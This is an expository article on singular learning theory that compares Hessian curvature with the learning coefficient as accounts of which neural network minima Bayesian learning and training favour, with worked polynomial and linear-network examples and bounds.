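# When degeneracy and curvature favour different solutions in neural networks

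## Two measures of how much parameter space surrounds a solution

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training changes these values step by step to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. Most networks have more parameters than the examples can determine, so many different settings reach about the same low loss, and these settings may give different outputs on inputs outside the examples. A network need not be huge to have this freedom. Levine (2026) recalls in *Math for AI Safety* that a two-layer network with only 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions.

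Two accounts describe which of these settings learning should favour. On the curvature account, learning favours flat minima, around which the loss rises gently. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, call the link between flatness and good prediction folklore and trace it to papers from 1993 and 1997. On the degeneracy account, which comes from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, learning favours minima around which many changes to the parameters make little or no difference to what the network computes. Both accounts rest on the volume of parameter space around a solution in which the network performs nearly as well as at the solution itself, but they differ over which feature of that volume matters.

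### Volume near a minimum

Let the vector w hold the network's d parameters, and let L(w) be the loss averaged over the data distribution. In most of the theory, the loss on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. A minimum w₀ is a parameter setting with no lower-loss setting nearby. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of L at w₀. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures in d perpendicular directions, and its rank is the number of nonzero eigenvalues.

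For a small tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters near w₀ whose loss is within ε of L(w₀). In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) interpret this volume as a description length, since locating these parameters takes more bits when they fill a smaller share of the neighbourhood.

Suppose first that every eigenvalue h₁, …, h_d is positive. Close to w₀ the loss then exceeds its minimum by about ½(h₁u₁² + … + h_d·u_d²), where uᵢ is the distance moved along the i-th direction. The parameters within tolerance fill an ellipsoid that reaches √(2ε/hᵢ) along that direction. Multiplying the reaches together gives the quadratic volume law:

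V(ε) = c·ε^(d/2), with c = B·2^(d/2) / √(det H).

Here B is the volume of the unit ball in d dimensions, and det H is the determinant of H, the product of its eigenvalues. Curvature affects only the constant c. The exponent is half the number of parameters, so it is the same at every minimum of this kind.

Neural networks seldom have such minima. If the weights leading out of some unit are all zero, for instance, the weights leading into it can take any value without effect. Statisticians call a model singular when different parameters give the same function or when the Hessian has zero eigenvalues at an optimum, and regular otherwise. Murfet and colleagues point out that for feedforward networks of ReLU units (units that pass positive inputs on and turn negative ones into zero) the Hessian has zero eigenvalues at every parameter that reproduces the true function. One zero eigenvalue is enough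 to make det H zero and the constant c infinite. Watanabe's law covers these cases too:

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1) as ε shrinks to zero.

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, a positive rational number. The multiplicity m is a whole number that determines the power of the logarithm. Watanabe defined both for the whole parameter space, and Lau and colleagues adapted them to the neighbourhood of one minimum. Here λ means the local coefficient unless it is called "global". At a regular minimum, λ = d/2 and m = 1, which recovers the quadratic law. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) compares the two laws and summarises the difference by saying that local volume is determined by curvature in classical models and by degeneracy in deep learning.

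Two parameters are enough to show the difference. Lau and colleagues compare the losses w₁² + w₂² and w₁²·w₂⁴, which both have a minimum at the origin. Levine uses w₁²·w₂², which shows where the logarithm comes from. On the square where both parameters run from −1 to 1, which has area 4, one can calculate the exact area where each loss is below ε (for w₁² + w₂², as long as ε is at most 1).

| Loss | V(ε) | λ | m | Area at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Area at ε = 10⁻⁸ |
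|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | π·ε | 1 | 1 | 0.00031 | 0.000000031 |
| w₁²·w₂² | 4·ε^(1/2) + 2·ε^(1/2)·log(1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.0041 |
| w₁²·w₂⁴ | 8·ε^(1/4) − 4·ε^(1/2) | 1/4 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.080 |

The loss w₁² + w₂² is a round bowl, and its good parameters form a disc. The loss w₁²·w₂⁴ is zero along both axes, so its good parameters form a cross. The arm where w₂ is near zero has a width of order ε^(1/4), because the loss there grows with the fourth power of w₂. The other arm has a width of order ε^(1/2), so its share of the area becomes negligible as the tolerance ε shrinks. When ε drops by a factor of ten thousand, the disc's area shrinks by the same factor, but the cross's area shrinks by a factor of only about ten. For w₁²·w₂², the two arms shrink at the same rate, which produces the logarithm and raises m to 2.

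If the loss is a product of even powers of the parameters, λ is one divided by the largest power, and m is the number of parameters raised to that power. A theorem of Hironaka in algebraic geometry guarantees that a change of coordinates puts other analytic losses into this form, but the calculation of λ and m must then correct for how the change stretches volume. This calculation can be done by hand only for small models. For large ones, researchers estimate λ by sampling parameters near the solution.

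Murfet and colleagues describe an intermediate case. They call a model minimally singular when the loss near each true parameter is a sum of squares in some of the coordinates and does not depend on the others. The quadratic law then holds in the coordinates that affect the loss, and λ is half the rank of the Hessian. In general, half the rank is only a lower bound on λ. For example, the loss w₁²·w₂⁴ is not minimally singular at the origin, where its Hessian is zero but λ is 1/4.

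### From volume to the posterior

Volume matters in Bayesian learning because the learner averages its predictions over many parameter settings instead of using only the one with the lowest loss. It starts with a prior φ(w), a probability density over parameters before any data. After n examples, it averages over the posterior, whose density is proportional to φ(w)·exp(−n·L_n(w)), where L_n is the average loss on those examples.

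A region's posterior mass is proportional to the integral of φ(w)·exp(−n·L_n(w)) over the region. The region's free energy F is minus the logarithm of this integral, so the region with the lowest free energy holds the most mass.

The link to V(ε) is short. A parameter whose loss exceeds the minimum by Δ has its weight cut by a factor exp(−nΔ). For Δ well below 1/n the cut is negligible, and for Δ many times 1/n almost nothing remains. The mass around w₀ is therefore roughly exp(−n·L_n(w₀)) times the prior density there times V(1/n). More data means a smaller tolerance, which is the reason Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give for the limit of small ε in the definition of λ. Taking minus the logarithm, and inserting each volume law at ε = 1/n, gives two expansions of the free energy. For a regular minimum,

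F ≈ n·L_n(w₀) + (d/2)·log n + ½·log det H − (d/2)·log 2π − log φ(w₀),

and for a singular one,

F ≈ n·L_n(w₀) + λ·log n − (m−1)·log log n + constant.

This rough argument gives the correct powers of n. The exact constants in the regular formula come from the Laplace approximation, which replaces the integrand with a Gaussian. The "constant" in the singular formula is a random quantity that stays bounded as n grows. Watanabe proved the formula for losses that are analytic and satisfy a condition on the variance of the log-likelihood. Lau and colleagues extend it to a single neighbourhood, provided that no equally good point nearby is more degenerate than w₀. They concede that it is unclear whether the variance condition holds for real data, where there may be no setting of the network's parameters that reproduces the true distribution.

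The two formulas lead to different conclusions about whether large networks are reasonable models. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for choosing between statistical models, penalises each model by (d/2)·log n, and by this criterion one should almost never choose a deep network. Murfet and colleagues argue that the criterion relies on the Laplace approximation, which does not apply to deep networks, and that the right penalty is λ·log n, where λ may be far smaller than d/2.

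### Exponents against constants

If two minima of a regular model have equal loss and equal prior density, the terms in n and log n cancel, and their free energies differ by half the logarithm of the ratio of their Hessian determinants. The flatter minimum therefore holds more posterior mass, by a factor that does not change with the amount of data. Within a regular model, then, the curvature account is correct about the posterior, and degeneracy does not distinguish the minima because they all have λ = d/2.

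In a singular model the two minima can have different learning coefficients. The odds in favour of the minimum with the smaller coefficient then grow like n raised to the difference, apart from logarithms. This growth eventually outweighs any fixed advantage in curvature that the other minimum has. For example, dividing the round bowl w₁² + w₂² by 2,420 flattens it enough that, at ε = 10⁻⁴ (ten thousand examples), its good region is as large as that of w₁²·w₂⁴. At ε = 10⁻⁸ (a hundred million examples), the flattened bowl's good region is about a thousand times smaller than that of w₁²·w₂⁴.

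But a lower λ guarantees a larger good region only once n is large, and curvature can matter more at smaller n. In the same calculation, the flattened bowl has the larger good region when there are fewer than ten thousand examples, even though its λ is higher. In a network with many parameters, the constants can be enormous. Halving the curvature in a thousand directions lowers ½·log det H by about 347, whereas a gap of ½ in λ contributes only about 7 at a million examples.

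Both accounts concern minima of comparable loss, because a fixed difference in L is multiplied by n and so eventually outgrows even λ·log n. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) notes that the terms of order n, log n and log log n and the constant term can all compete when one compares particular solutions.

### What to do when the determinant is zero

Work in the curvature tradition has known about zero eigenvalues for a long time, and it has two ways round them.

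One approach is to add a constant to every eigenvalue of the Hessian. In *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith and Le (2017) add to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared parameters, which amounts to a Gaussian prior, and take the Hessian of the total. This raises each eigenvalue by the penalty constant, a. Their estimate of the fraction of prior parameter space consistent with the data, called the Occam factor, is the product of √(a/eigenvalue) over all directions. A direction in which the original loss has no curvature contributes √(a/a) = 1, so it doesn't change the product. Away from exact minima, they include only eigenvalues that are at least a.

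Smith and Le's loss is a sum over n examples, so after this repair an eigenvalue of the total Hessian is about n·h + a, where h is the curvature of the average loss and a is the added constant. Each eigenvalue adds ½·log((n·h + a)/a) to the free energy. This is zero when h = 0 and approaches ½·log n plus a constant when h is positive. Summed over all directions, the log n contributions come to half the Hessian rank times log n. Adding a constant is therefore the same as assuming that λ equals half the rank, which is correct in the minimally singular case but wrong in more singular ones. For example, at the origin of w₁²·w₂⁴, the repaired formula has no log n term, while the true term is ¼·log n.

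The alternative is to drop the zero eigenvalues and multiply the rest, which gives the pseudo-determinant. Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026) use it in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* to study the effect of splitting a neuron into copies that together compute what the original did. An even split leaves the pseudo-determinant unchanged, while a split into shares of 0.9 and 0.1 multiplies it by 1.64, so the volume perpendicular to the flat directions shrinks. The method is reliable here because the split adds only zero eigenvalues, so the rank stays the same.

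Between minima of different rank it breaks down. Let one minimum have the non-zero eigenvalues 2 and 2, and another the single non-zero eigenvalue 3. The pseudo-determinants are 4 and 3, and the second minimum looks flatter. Now measure the loss in units ten times larger. The eigenvalues become 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, the pseudo-determinants 0.04 and 0.3, and the order has reversed although nothing about the network has changed. Murfet and colleagues reach the same difficulty from the volume side: if one divides V(ε) by ε^(d/2) to get a measure of flatness, the tolerance cancels for a regular minimum but not for one with flat directions. *Symmetry Constraints Regularize Neural Quantum State Learning* — 

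a 2026 paper on networks that represent quantum states — accordingly keeps two numbers, the count of positive eigenvalues and their product.

In trained networks, even the number of flat directions is uncertain. Zhang, Saxe and colleagues (2018), in *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning*, computed Hessians for a network of 1,320 parameters that distinguished aeroplanes from cars. About a tenth of the eigenvalues were slightly negative, which cannot happen at a true minimum, and many positive ones were close to zero. They took the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue as an indication of the numerical error and discarded every eigenvalue smaller than that. The rule is sensible, but it means that which directions count as flat depends on numerical error.

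Lau and colleagues judge that the determinant formula, suitably repaired, is valid only for a very benign type of degeneracy. Murfet and colleagues tried the Laplace approximation on the last layers of small ReLU networks, and its prediction errors were at least ten times those of the other approximations they compared. This is evidence that a Gaussian approximates the posterior poorly, but it does not show that λ ranks minima correctly.

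### Favoured by the posterior, reached by training, good on new data

Calling a solution "preferred" can mean that the posterior puts most of its mass there, that training tends to end there, or that the solution predicts well on new data. The free-energy formulas determine only the first of these.

Unlike Bayesian learning, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, follows noisy gradients from small batches of examples along a single path and stops at a single parameter. Levine calls it a central open question whether the geometry that governs the posterior also predicts where gradient descent ends up. Lau and colleagues say the role of λ is rigorously established only for Bayesian learning, but they suspect it extends to SGD. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) distinguish sudden changes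 during training from sudden changes in the posterior and hypothesize that the two are connected.

The curvature account also has an argument about training. Zhang and colleagues show that the noise of SGD is stronger along steep directions, which should help it escape narrow basins. In 50 runs on their aeroplane task, SGD reached solutions with a smaller product of eigenvalues, on average, than a process with noise of the same size that was no stronger along steep directions. This is some evidence that training tends towards solutions with larger volumes. It cannot show which account is right, because Zhang and colleagues discarded the eigenvalues for the directions on which the accounts disagree.

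When the model can represent the true distribution, Watanabe's theory gives an expected error of about λ/n for Bayesian prediction on new data, where λ is the global value. This result applies to predictions averaged over the whole posterior, whereas a trained network is a single point in parameter space. Murfet and colleagues note that the error for a single best-fitting point is C/n, where C equals λ in regular models and is generally larger in singular ones. Levine stresses that the λ/n result also applies only to new data from the same source as the training examples.

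Smith and Le offer evidence for the curvature measure. They trained a linear classifier on 800 images of handwritten zeros and ones, varying the strength of the penalty. The strength with the best Laplace estimate, computed from the training images alone, also gave the lowest test loss. However, their classifier has only one minimum, so the experiment compares penalty strengths rather than competing solutions.

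A low λ does not imply simplicity in the everyday sense either. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one parameter w between 0 and 1 that computes w⁸·f₁ + (1 − w⁸)·f₂, where f₁ is a simple function such as the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table. The learning coefficient λ is 1/2 for the simple function and 1/16 for the lookup table, because the eighth power makes the model's output barely change with w near w = 0. They consider the example contrived and think λ may measure a complexity that depends less on the choice of model in real networks, but they leave this question for future work.

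## Minima with the same Hessian eigenvalues and different learning coefficients

If two minima have the same loss and the same Hessian eigenvalues, they also have the same summary measures of curvature, such as the determinant, trace and largest eigenvalue, so curvature gives no reason to prefer either. Their learning coefficients (λ) can still differ, because λ also depends on how the loss rises in directions where the second derivative is zero.

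### Polynomials in two parameters

The losses x², x² + y⁶ and x² + y⁴, with parameters x and y, all have Hessian eigenvalues 2 and 0 at the origin. Moving from the origin along y leaves the first loss unchanged, but raises the second at sixth order and the third at fourth order.

One can calculate how much difference this makes. For x² + y^(2k), a tolerance of ε allows y to reach ε^(1/(2k)) on either side, and at each y it allows x to reach √(ε − y^(2k)). Substituting y = ε^(1/(2k))·t takes ε out of the integral:

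V(ε) = 4·ε^(1/2 + 1/(2k)) · ∫₀¹ √(1 − t^(2k)) dt.

The integral is about 0.874 for k = 2 and 0.911 for k = 3. The table gives the results on the square where both parameters run from −1 to 1, and also includes two losses whose Hessian is zero at the origin.

| Loss | Hessian eigenvalues | V(ε) | λ | m | Area at ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 2, 0 | 4·ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 | 0.0040 |
| x² + y⁶ | 2, 0 | 3.64·ε^(2/3) | 2/3 | 1 | 0.00036 |
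| x² + y⁴ | 2, 0 | 3.50·ε^(3/4) | 3/4 | 1 | 0.00011 |
| x²y² | 0, 0 | 4·ε^(1/2) + 2·ε^(1/2)·log(1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 | 0.032 |
| x⁴ + y⁴ | 0, 0 | 3.71·ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 | 0.0037 |

The area for x² + y⁶ is 1.04·ε^(−1/12) times the area for x² + y⁴. This ratio is only about 3.3 at ε = 10⁻⁶, which corresponds to a million examples, and reaches 10 only when ε falls to about 1.6 × 10⁻¹². A modest change in curvature can offset the difference. Dividing the x² term of x² + y⁴ by 11, for example, makes the two areas about equal at ε = 10⁻⁶. A difference in λ can therefore have little effect at any realistic amount of data.

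However, the effect accumulates over many directions. Suppose one loss is the sum of 100 copies of x² + y⁶, each with its own two parameters, and another is the same sum with x² + y⁴. The posterior weight exp(−n·L) is a product over the copies. With a flat prior and a million examples, each copy favours x² + y⁶ by a factor of about 3.2, so the total advantage is a factor of about 10⁵¹.

The losses x²y² and x⁴ + y⁴ have the same Hessian eigenvalues and the same λ, but different multiplicities. At ε = 10⁻⁶ the good region of x²y² is 8.5 times larger, a difference that comparing λ alone would miss. The logarithmic factor from the multiplicity has a larger effect at that tolerance than the difference of 1/12 in λ between x² + y⁶ and x² + y⁴, and this remains true as ε shrinks to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶.

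For polynomials in two parameters, λ can be found graphically. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, turn this method into an algorithm that always terminates. Each term x^α·y^β gives a point (α, β), and the Newton polygon is the convex hull of these points and everything above and to the right of each one. The diagonal α = β enters the polygon at a point (δ, δ), and λ = 1/δ. For x² + y⁴, the boundary runs from (2, 0) to (0, 4) and meets the diagonal at δ = 4/3, so λ = 3/4.

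This rule can fail when the valley bends. The loss (y − x²)² also has Hessian eigenvalues 2 and 0 at the origin, but its λ is 1/2. It is zero along the parabola y = x², and in the coordinates x and y − x² it is just the square of the second coordinate. In the original coordinates, the loss equals x⁴ along the line y = 0, and its Newton polygon again gives 3/4, incorrectly this time. The algorithm detects such cases and substitutes new coordinates until the polygon gives the right answer. The general relation between λ and the Hessian also relies on following the valley floor.

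### A lower bound from the splitting lemma

*Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) gives a full proof that λ is at least half the Hessian rank at any local minimum of an analytic expected loss. Earlier work had only sketched a proof.

We place the minimum at the origin, subtract its loss so that L = 0 there, and write r for the Hessian rank. We then rotate the coordinates so that u covers the r directions with positive curvature and v covers the other d − r directions. The splitting lemma separates u from v in three steps.

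1. For each small v, find the value of u at which the loss is lowest. The curvature in u is positive, so the implicit function theorem guarantees exactly one such value near zero, σ(v), and it varies smoothly with v. The points (σ(v), v) trace the valley floor. Let g(v) be the loss on the floor.
2. Measure u from the floor instead of from zero. The slope in u is now zero along the floor, so Taylor's formula gives L = g(v) + uᵀB(u, v)u, where B is a matrix that is positive definite near the origin.
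3. Replace u by B^(1/2)·u. The loss becomes L = |u|² + g(v).

The floor function g is nonnegative near the origin because the origin is a minimum. The first and second derivatives of g are zero at the origin. The change of coordinates leaves λ unchanged because it scales volume only by factors between two positive constants.

The bound follows from comparing two regions. Wherever |u|² + g(v) is at most ε, |u|² is also at most ε. The good region therefore lies inside a region whose volume is proportional to ε^(r/2), so its volume shrinks at least that fast, which gives λ ≥ r/2. Muta and Imaizumi make the same comparison with an integral whose largest pole gives λ.

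The lemma also shows exactly what the Hessian leaves out. Learning coefficients add when a loss is the sum of two functions of separate coordinates, so

λ = r/2 + λ(g),

where λ(g) is the learning coefficient of the valley floor. It is 0 for x², 1/6 for x² + y⁶ and 1/4 for x² + y⁴.

### An upper bound, and how loose the pair can be

The floor cannot be arbitrarily steep either. Its second-order terms are zero, and a third-order term would make it negative on one side of the minimum, so it rises at fourth order or more slowly. Near the origin g(v) is therefore at most some constant C times |v|⁴. The good region contains every point with |u|² ≤ ε/2 and |v|⁴ ≤ ε/(2C), and the volume of those points is proportional to ε^(r/2 + (d−r)/4). This gives

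r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4.

*The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient* (Bushnaq, 2024) proves the upper bound by rescaling the curved directions by n^(−1/2) and the others by n^(−1/4) in the Bayesian integral. The original post had a 3 in place of the 4 until Dmitry Vaintrob pointed out the improvement. *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) cites an equivalent result from a 2017 paper by Shaowei Lin for losses that are sums of squares. The loss x² attains the lower bound and x² + y⁴ attains the upper one, so nobody can improve either bound using the Hessian rank alone.

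Together, the bounds restrict λ to a range whose width is a quarter of the number of zero eigenvalues. Bushnaq concludes that the eigenvalues can give a good idea of λ, especially when few are zero. When most are zero, the bounds are much looser. In a network with a million parameters and 10,000 nonzero eigenvalues, λ could be anywhere from 5,000 to 252,500.

Trained networks look more like the second case. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) studies three-layer ReLU networks that learn to tell apart k clusters of points, and traces their spectra to nearby configurations with more symmetry. At one family of global minima, only 2k − 1 eigenvalues stay away from zero, which is 29 for 15 clusters. The many zero eigenvalues do not come from having too few examples, since they persist when examples outnumber parameters. ReLU networks are not analytic, so the two bounds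 do not strictly apply to them. Eigenvalues that are small but not zero are a separate measurement problem.

Some zero eigenvalues come from continuous symmetries of the network, and those directions add nothing to λ. Graziani removes these directions before applying the upper bound to polynomial networks, whose activation raises its input to a fixed power. The bound then becomes (d′ + r)/4, where d′ is the number of parameters minus the number of symmetry directions. Information about higher derivatives would also help, because if the fourth-order terms of the floor vanish as well, the same argument replaces the 4 in Bushnaq's bound with a 6.

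### Three minima of one linear network

Muta and Imaizumi calculate the learning coefficient λ at several minima of the same model. Their main example is reduced-rank regression, a linear network that multiplies its input by a matrix V and then by a matrix U. Here V maps 3 inputs to 2 hidden units and U maps those to 10 outputs, for a total of 26 parameters. The target matrix T copies the first input to the first output and sets the other nine outputs to zero, which requires only one of the two hidden units. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the loss is the sum of the squared entries of UV − T.

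The comparison uses three parameter settings that all reproduce the target exactly. At w₁ the spare unit has a nonzero outgoing weight, and its incoming weights are all zero. At w₂ it has a nonzero incoming weight, and its outgoing weights are all zero. At w₃ all of its weights are zero.

The Hessian ranks follow from a count of dimensions. A small change P in U and Q in V changes the product by PV + UQ to first order, and the Hessian rank is the dimension of the space of matrices that this expression can produce. It cannot produce changes that lie outside both the column space of U and the row space of V. With 10 outputs and 3 inputs,

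Hessian rank = 10·3 − (10 − rank U)·(3 − rank V).

| Minimum | rank U | rank V | Hessian rank | Lower bound | λ | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 2 | 1 | 14 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| w₂ | 1 | 2 | 21 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 11.75 |
| w₃ | 1 | 1 | 12 | 6 | 7 | 9.5 |

At w₁ and w₂, λ is exactly half the rank of the Hessian. At w₃, half the rank is 6, but λ is 7. The Hessian has rank 14 at w₁ and 12 at w₃, so ranking minima by the number of curved directions would put w₃ ahead of w₁, although both have λ = 7.

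The missing 1 comes from the spare unit. Near w₃ the loss behaves like 12 squares plus |p|²·|q|², where p holds nine of the spare unit's outgoing weights and q holds two of its incoming weights. This product is zero whenever p or q is zero. Most of the region where it is small has q close to zero and p free, so the two weights in q contribute 2/2 = 1 to λ. If p moves slightly away from zero while q stays at zero, the loss remains zero and λ remains 7, but the Hessian rank jumps from 12 to 14. The rank of 12 therefore describes the point w₃ itself, while λ measures the volume of the low-loss region around it.

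Muta and Imaizumi also calculate λ for a linear network with three weight matrices and a target of zero. For layers of 5, 3, 2 and 1 units, their formulas give 1, 3/2 and 5/2, depending on which matrix is zero. (They print 1/2 for the first value, apparently by mistake, since that would violate their own theorem.) At all three minima, λ equals half the Hessian rank. Lau and colleagues had not expected λ to differ much between the global minima of such networks, though they said they were not certain. Their experiments used randomly chosen minima, whereas Muta and Imaizumi selected minima that would differ. Hitchcock and Hoogland use the same variation to test samplers against known values of λ, generating parameters of differing degeneracy within one linear network.

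### What the inequality implies for prediction

Muta and Imaizumi use the rank inequality to connect λ with performance on new data for ordinary training, without averaging over a posterior. They first bound the covering number of a neighbourhood of a global minimum w₀, which is the number of functions needed to place one within distance τ of every function in the neighbourhood. This number is at most (1 + 2A/(τ − ρ))^(2λ), for a constant A and every τ above a threshold ρ that depends on the size of the neighbourhood. It follows that the expected loss exceeds the training loss by at most a constant times √(λ/n), plus a term for the size of the neighbourhood and a term for chance variation. The result applies to any trained network close enough to w₀.

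This supports the idea that minima with a small λ predict well, but it gives no reason to prefer λ to curvature. The proof derives the bound with the Hessian rank r as the exponent, then replaces r with 2λ, which is at least as large. The rank version is therefore at least as tight, and at w₃ it is tighter (12 against 14). The term for the size of the neighbourhood also does not shrink as n grows.

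Muta and Imaizumi also test the rank inequality on small nonlinear networks with three inputs, one output and a target of zero. The networks have either one hidden layer of 5 or 10 units or five hidden layers of 3 to 7 units. In the last hidden layer, some units have zero incoming weights and the rest have zero outgoing weights. All other weights are random. For each network, they compare the Hessian eigenvalues with an estimate of λ at five such weight settings. With GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, twice the estimate is roughly an upper limit on the number of large eigenvalues, with some fluctuation. With ReLU, the results do not clearly support the inequality, and the theorem does not cover ReLU networks because ReLU is not analytic.

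Since the inequality is a theorem for GELU networks, the experiment mainly checks the estimator. It does not show how far λ lies above half the Hessian rank, but this can be calculated for the single hidden layer of 5 units when two units have zero incoming weights and the other three have zero outgoing weights. The Hessian rank is then 6. The contributions of the two units with zero incoming weights can cancel to first order if their incoming weights move in opposite directions, so the loss rises only at fourth order in three further directions. These add 3/4 to λ, which is 3.75 instead of 3, half the rank.

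### Whether exactly matching spectra occur in networks

In reduced-rank regression the three minima have different Hessian ranks, so their spectra differ too. Changing the layer sizes produces an exact match. Take 2 inputs, 2 hidden units, 4 outputs and a target of zero, so that the loss is the sum of the squared entries of UV. Compare two minima:

- The incoming weights V are all zero, and each hidden unit has an outgoing weight of 1 to its own output. Near this point the loss behaves like the sum of the squares of the four entries of V, so λ = 2.
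- The outgoing weights U are all zero, and the only nonzero incoming weight, equal to 1, connects the first input to the first hidden unit. The loss behaves like four squares plus t²·|s|², where t is essentially the second unit's remaining incoming weight and s holds its four outgoing weights. The last term adds 1/2, so λ = 5/2.

At both minima the Hessian has the eigenvalue 2 four times and the eigenvalue 0 eight times, so no formula based only on the eigenvalues can distinguish them. Yet the volume around the first is larger than the volume around the second by a factor that grows like ε^(−1/2) as ε shrinks. Ignoring constants, this factor is about a thousand at ε = 10⁻⁶.

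The second minimum, however, lies where two sets of solutions cross. A small step along the larger set, with t kept at zero, breaks the match by raising the Hessian rank from 4 to 5, and half of 5 is the correct λ. The same thing happened at w₃. In these linear examples, half the Hessian rank differs from λ only at such crossings, and the two are equal at solutions arbitrarily close by.

*Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) calls deep linear networks "mildly singular", because their learning coefficient is at most half the codimension of the solution set (the number of independent conditions that define it). For example, Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, quotes an exact value of 3s²/8 for a linear network with s inputs, s hidden units and s outputs, when s is even and the target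 is zero. This equals half the Hessian rank at solutions where the weight matrices U and V both have rank s/2. The learning coefficient λ has the same value where all weights are zero. The Hessian vanishes there, and the rank bounds allow anything from 0 to s²/2.

In nonlinear networks, by contrast, the discrepancy can extend along a whole set of solutions. Kurumadani studies networks with one hidden layer that has more units than the target needs. A spare unit can be dead, with all its weights at zero, or it can copy the incoming weights of a useful unit. For one input, one output, tanh units and a target that needs one unit, the Hessian rank is 2 in both cases. With one spare unit, Kurumadani's formula gives λ = 3/2 if the unit is dead and 5/4 if it is a copy with an outgoing weight of zero. The formula is only an upper bound in general, but for tanh networks with one input it agrees with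 exact values that Miki Aoyagi had derived. With one output, copies have a λ no higher than dead units for up to nine spare units, and dead units have the lower λ beyond nine.

The form of the loss explains the difference. A dead unit with outgoing weight a and incoming weight b contributes a term like a²b², which adds 1/2 to λ and raises the multiplicity to 2. When two units have the same incoming weight, these weights can move in opposite directions so that the first-order changes cancel. The loss then rises only at fourth order, which adds 1/4 to λ. The same is true all along the line of solutions where the two units split the outgoing weight between them.

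For a suitable target, the eigenvalues agree exactly. Let the target be a·tanh(bx), and write S = tanh(bx) and T for the derivative of the target with respect to b. If the spare unit is dead, the two nonzero eigenvalues sum to 2·(E[S²] + E[T²]), where E is the average over inputs. If the two units share the outgoing weight equally, the sum is 2·(2·E[S²] + ½·E[T²]). Both cases have the same product of nonzero eigenvalues, consistent with Sareen and colleagues' earlier finding that an even split preserves the pseudo-determinant. The sums agree when E[T²] = 2·E[S²], which we can satisfy by choosing a, since T is proportional to a and S does not depend on it. The two minima then have identical spectra and compute the same function, but their learning coefficients are λ = 3/2 and λ = 5/4.

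This shows that the Hessian eigenvalues do not determine λ in a standard nonlinear network. However, the eigenvalues match exactly only for a specially chosen target, and the practical effect is small. The volume around the shared solution is larger by a factor of order ε^(−1/4)/log(1/ε), which is only 2.3 at ε = 10⁻⁶, ignoring constant factors, because the dead unit's higher multiplicity offsets much of the effect of its larger λ.

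When a network has no spare units, the Hessian can give the right λ. For polynomial networks, a family that includes the quadratic networks trained on modular addition, Graziani proves that λ is d′/2, with multiplicity 1, if the target needs all the units and the derivatives of the network's output have the largest possible rank, d′, at every parameter setting that produces the target. The Hessian rank is then also d′, so the Hessian gives the right λ. In some architectures the first condition implies the second. One example is a network whose activation is a cube or a higher power, with one hidden layer that is no wider than the input and at least as wide as the output. Where the rank of the derivatives drops below d′, λ is less than d′/2.

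Graziani's smallest example shows that the Hessian does not always determine λ when a unit is unnecessary. A network with one input, one hidden unit and one output computes b·aʳ·xʳ, where a and b are its weights and r ≥ 2 is the power in the activation. For a target of zero, the Hessian is zero everywhere on the line a = 0, including the origin, and λ depends on the activation. It is 1/(2r), which gives 1/4 for a squaring activation and 1/6 for a cubing one. At solutions with b = 0 and a ≠ 0, the Hessian has one positive eigenvalue and λ is 1/2.

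The gap can grow with depth. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues apply their algorithm to networks that reuse one two-by-two weight matrix in every layer, with entries that depend on two parameters. With squaring activations and a target of zero, λ at the origin is 1/4 for two layers, 3/28 for three, 1/20 for four and 3/124 for five. The Hessian is zero in all four cases, so the rank bounds only place λ between 0 and 1/2, while λ falls by a factor of about ten. These minima belong to different architectures, so they do not compete within one posterior, but they show how much λ can vary among minima with the same Hessian spectrum.

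In larger networks, near matches between spectra arise without special tuning. *Analytic Characterization of the Hessian in Shallow ReLU Models* (2020), 

which treats networks with one hidden layer, describes a family of spurious minima, meaning local minima whose loss is above the lowest possible. Their Hessian eigenvalues come within order 1/√k of those at the global minima, where k is the number of hidden units. The paper concludes that no notion of flatness based only on the Hessian spectrum can separate the two kinds of minima in this setting. It adds that SGD rarely finds the spurious ones from a standard initialisation. Since their loss is higher, the posterior rejects them through the term n·L whatever their λ, so this near match is evidence against relying on the spectrum alone but not evidence for the degeneracy account.

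## Minima with the same learning coefficient and different curvature

Some losses have a smooth valley of equally good solutions along which the learning coefficient λ stays the same while the curvature changes. The λ·log n term in the free energy is then equal for all of these solutions, so any preference among them must come from the constant term of the free energy or from how training moves through the valley.

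### A valley with λ = 1/2 everywhere

The loss L = (1 + y²)·x² is zero on the whole line x = 0. At the point (0, y) its Hessian eigenvalues are 2(1 + y²) and 0, so the curvature at y = 1 is twice the curvature at y = 0. The loss is at most ε when |x| ≤ √(ε/(1 + y²)). The area of this low-loss region around any stretch of the line is therefore proportional to ε^(1/2), so the learning coefficient is λ = 1/2 and the multiplicity is m = 1 at every point on the line.

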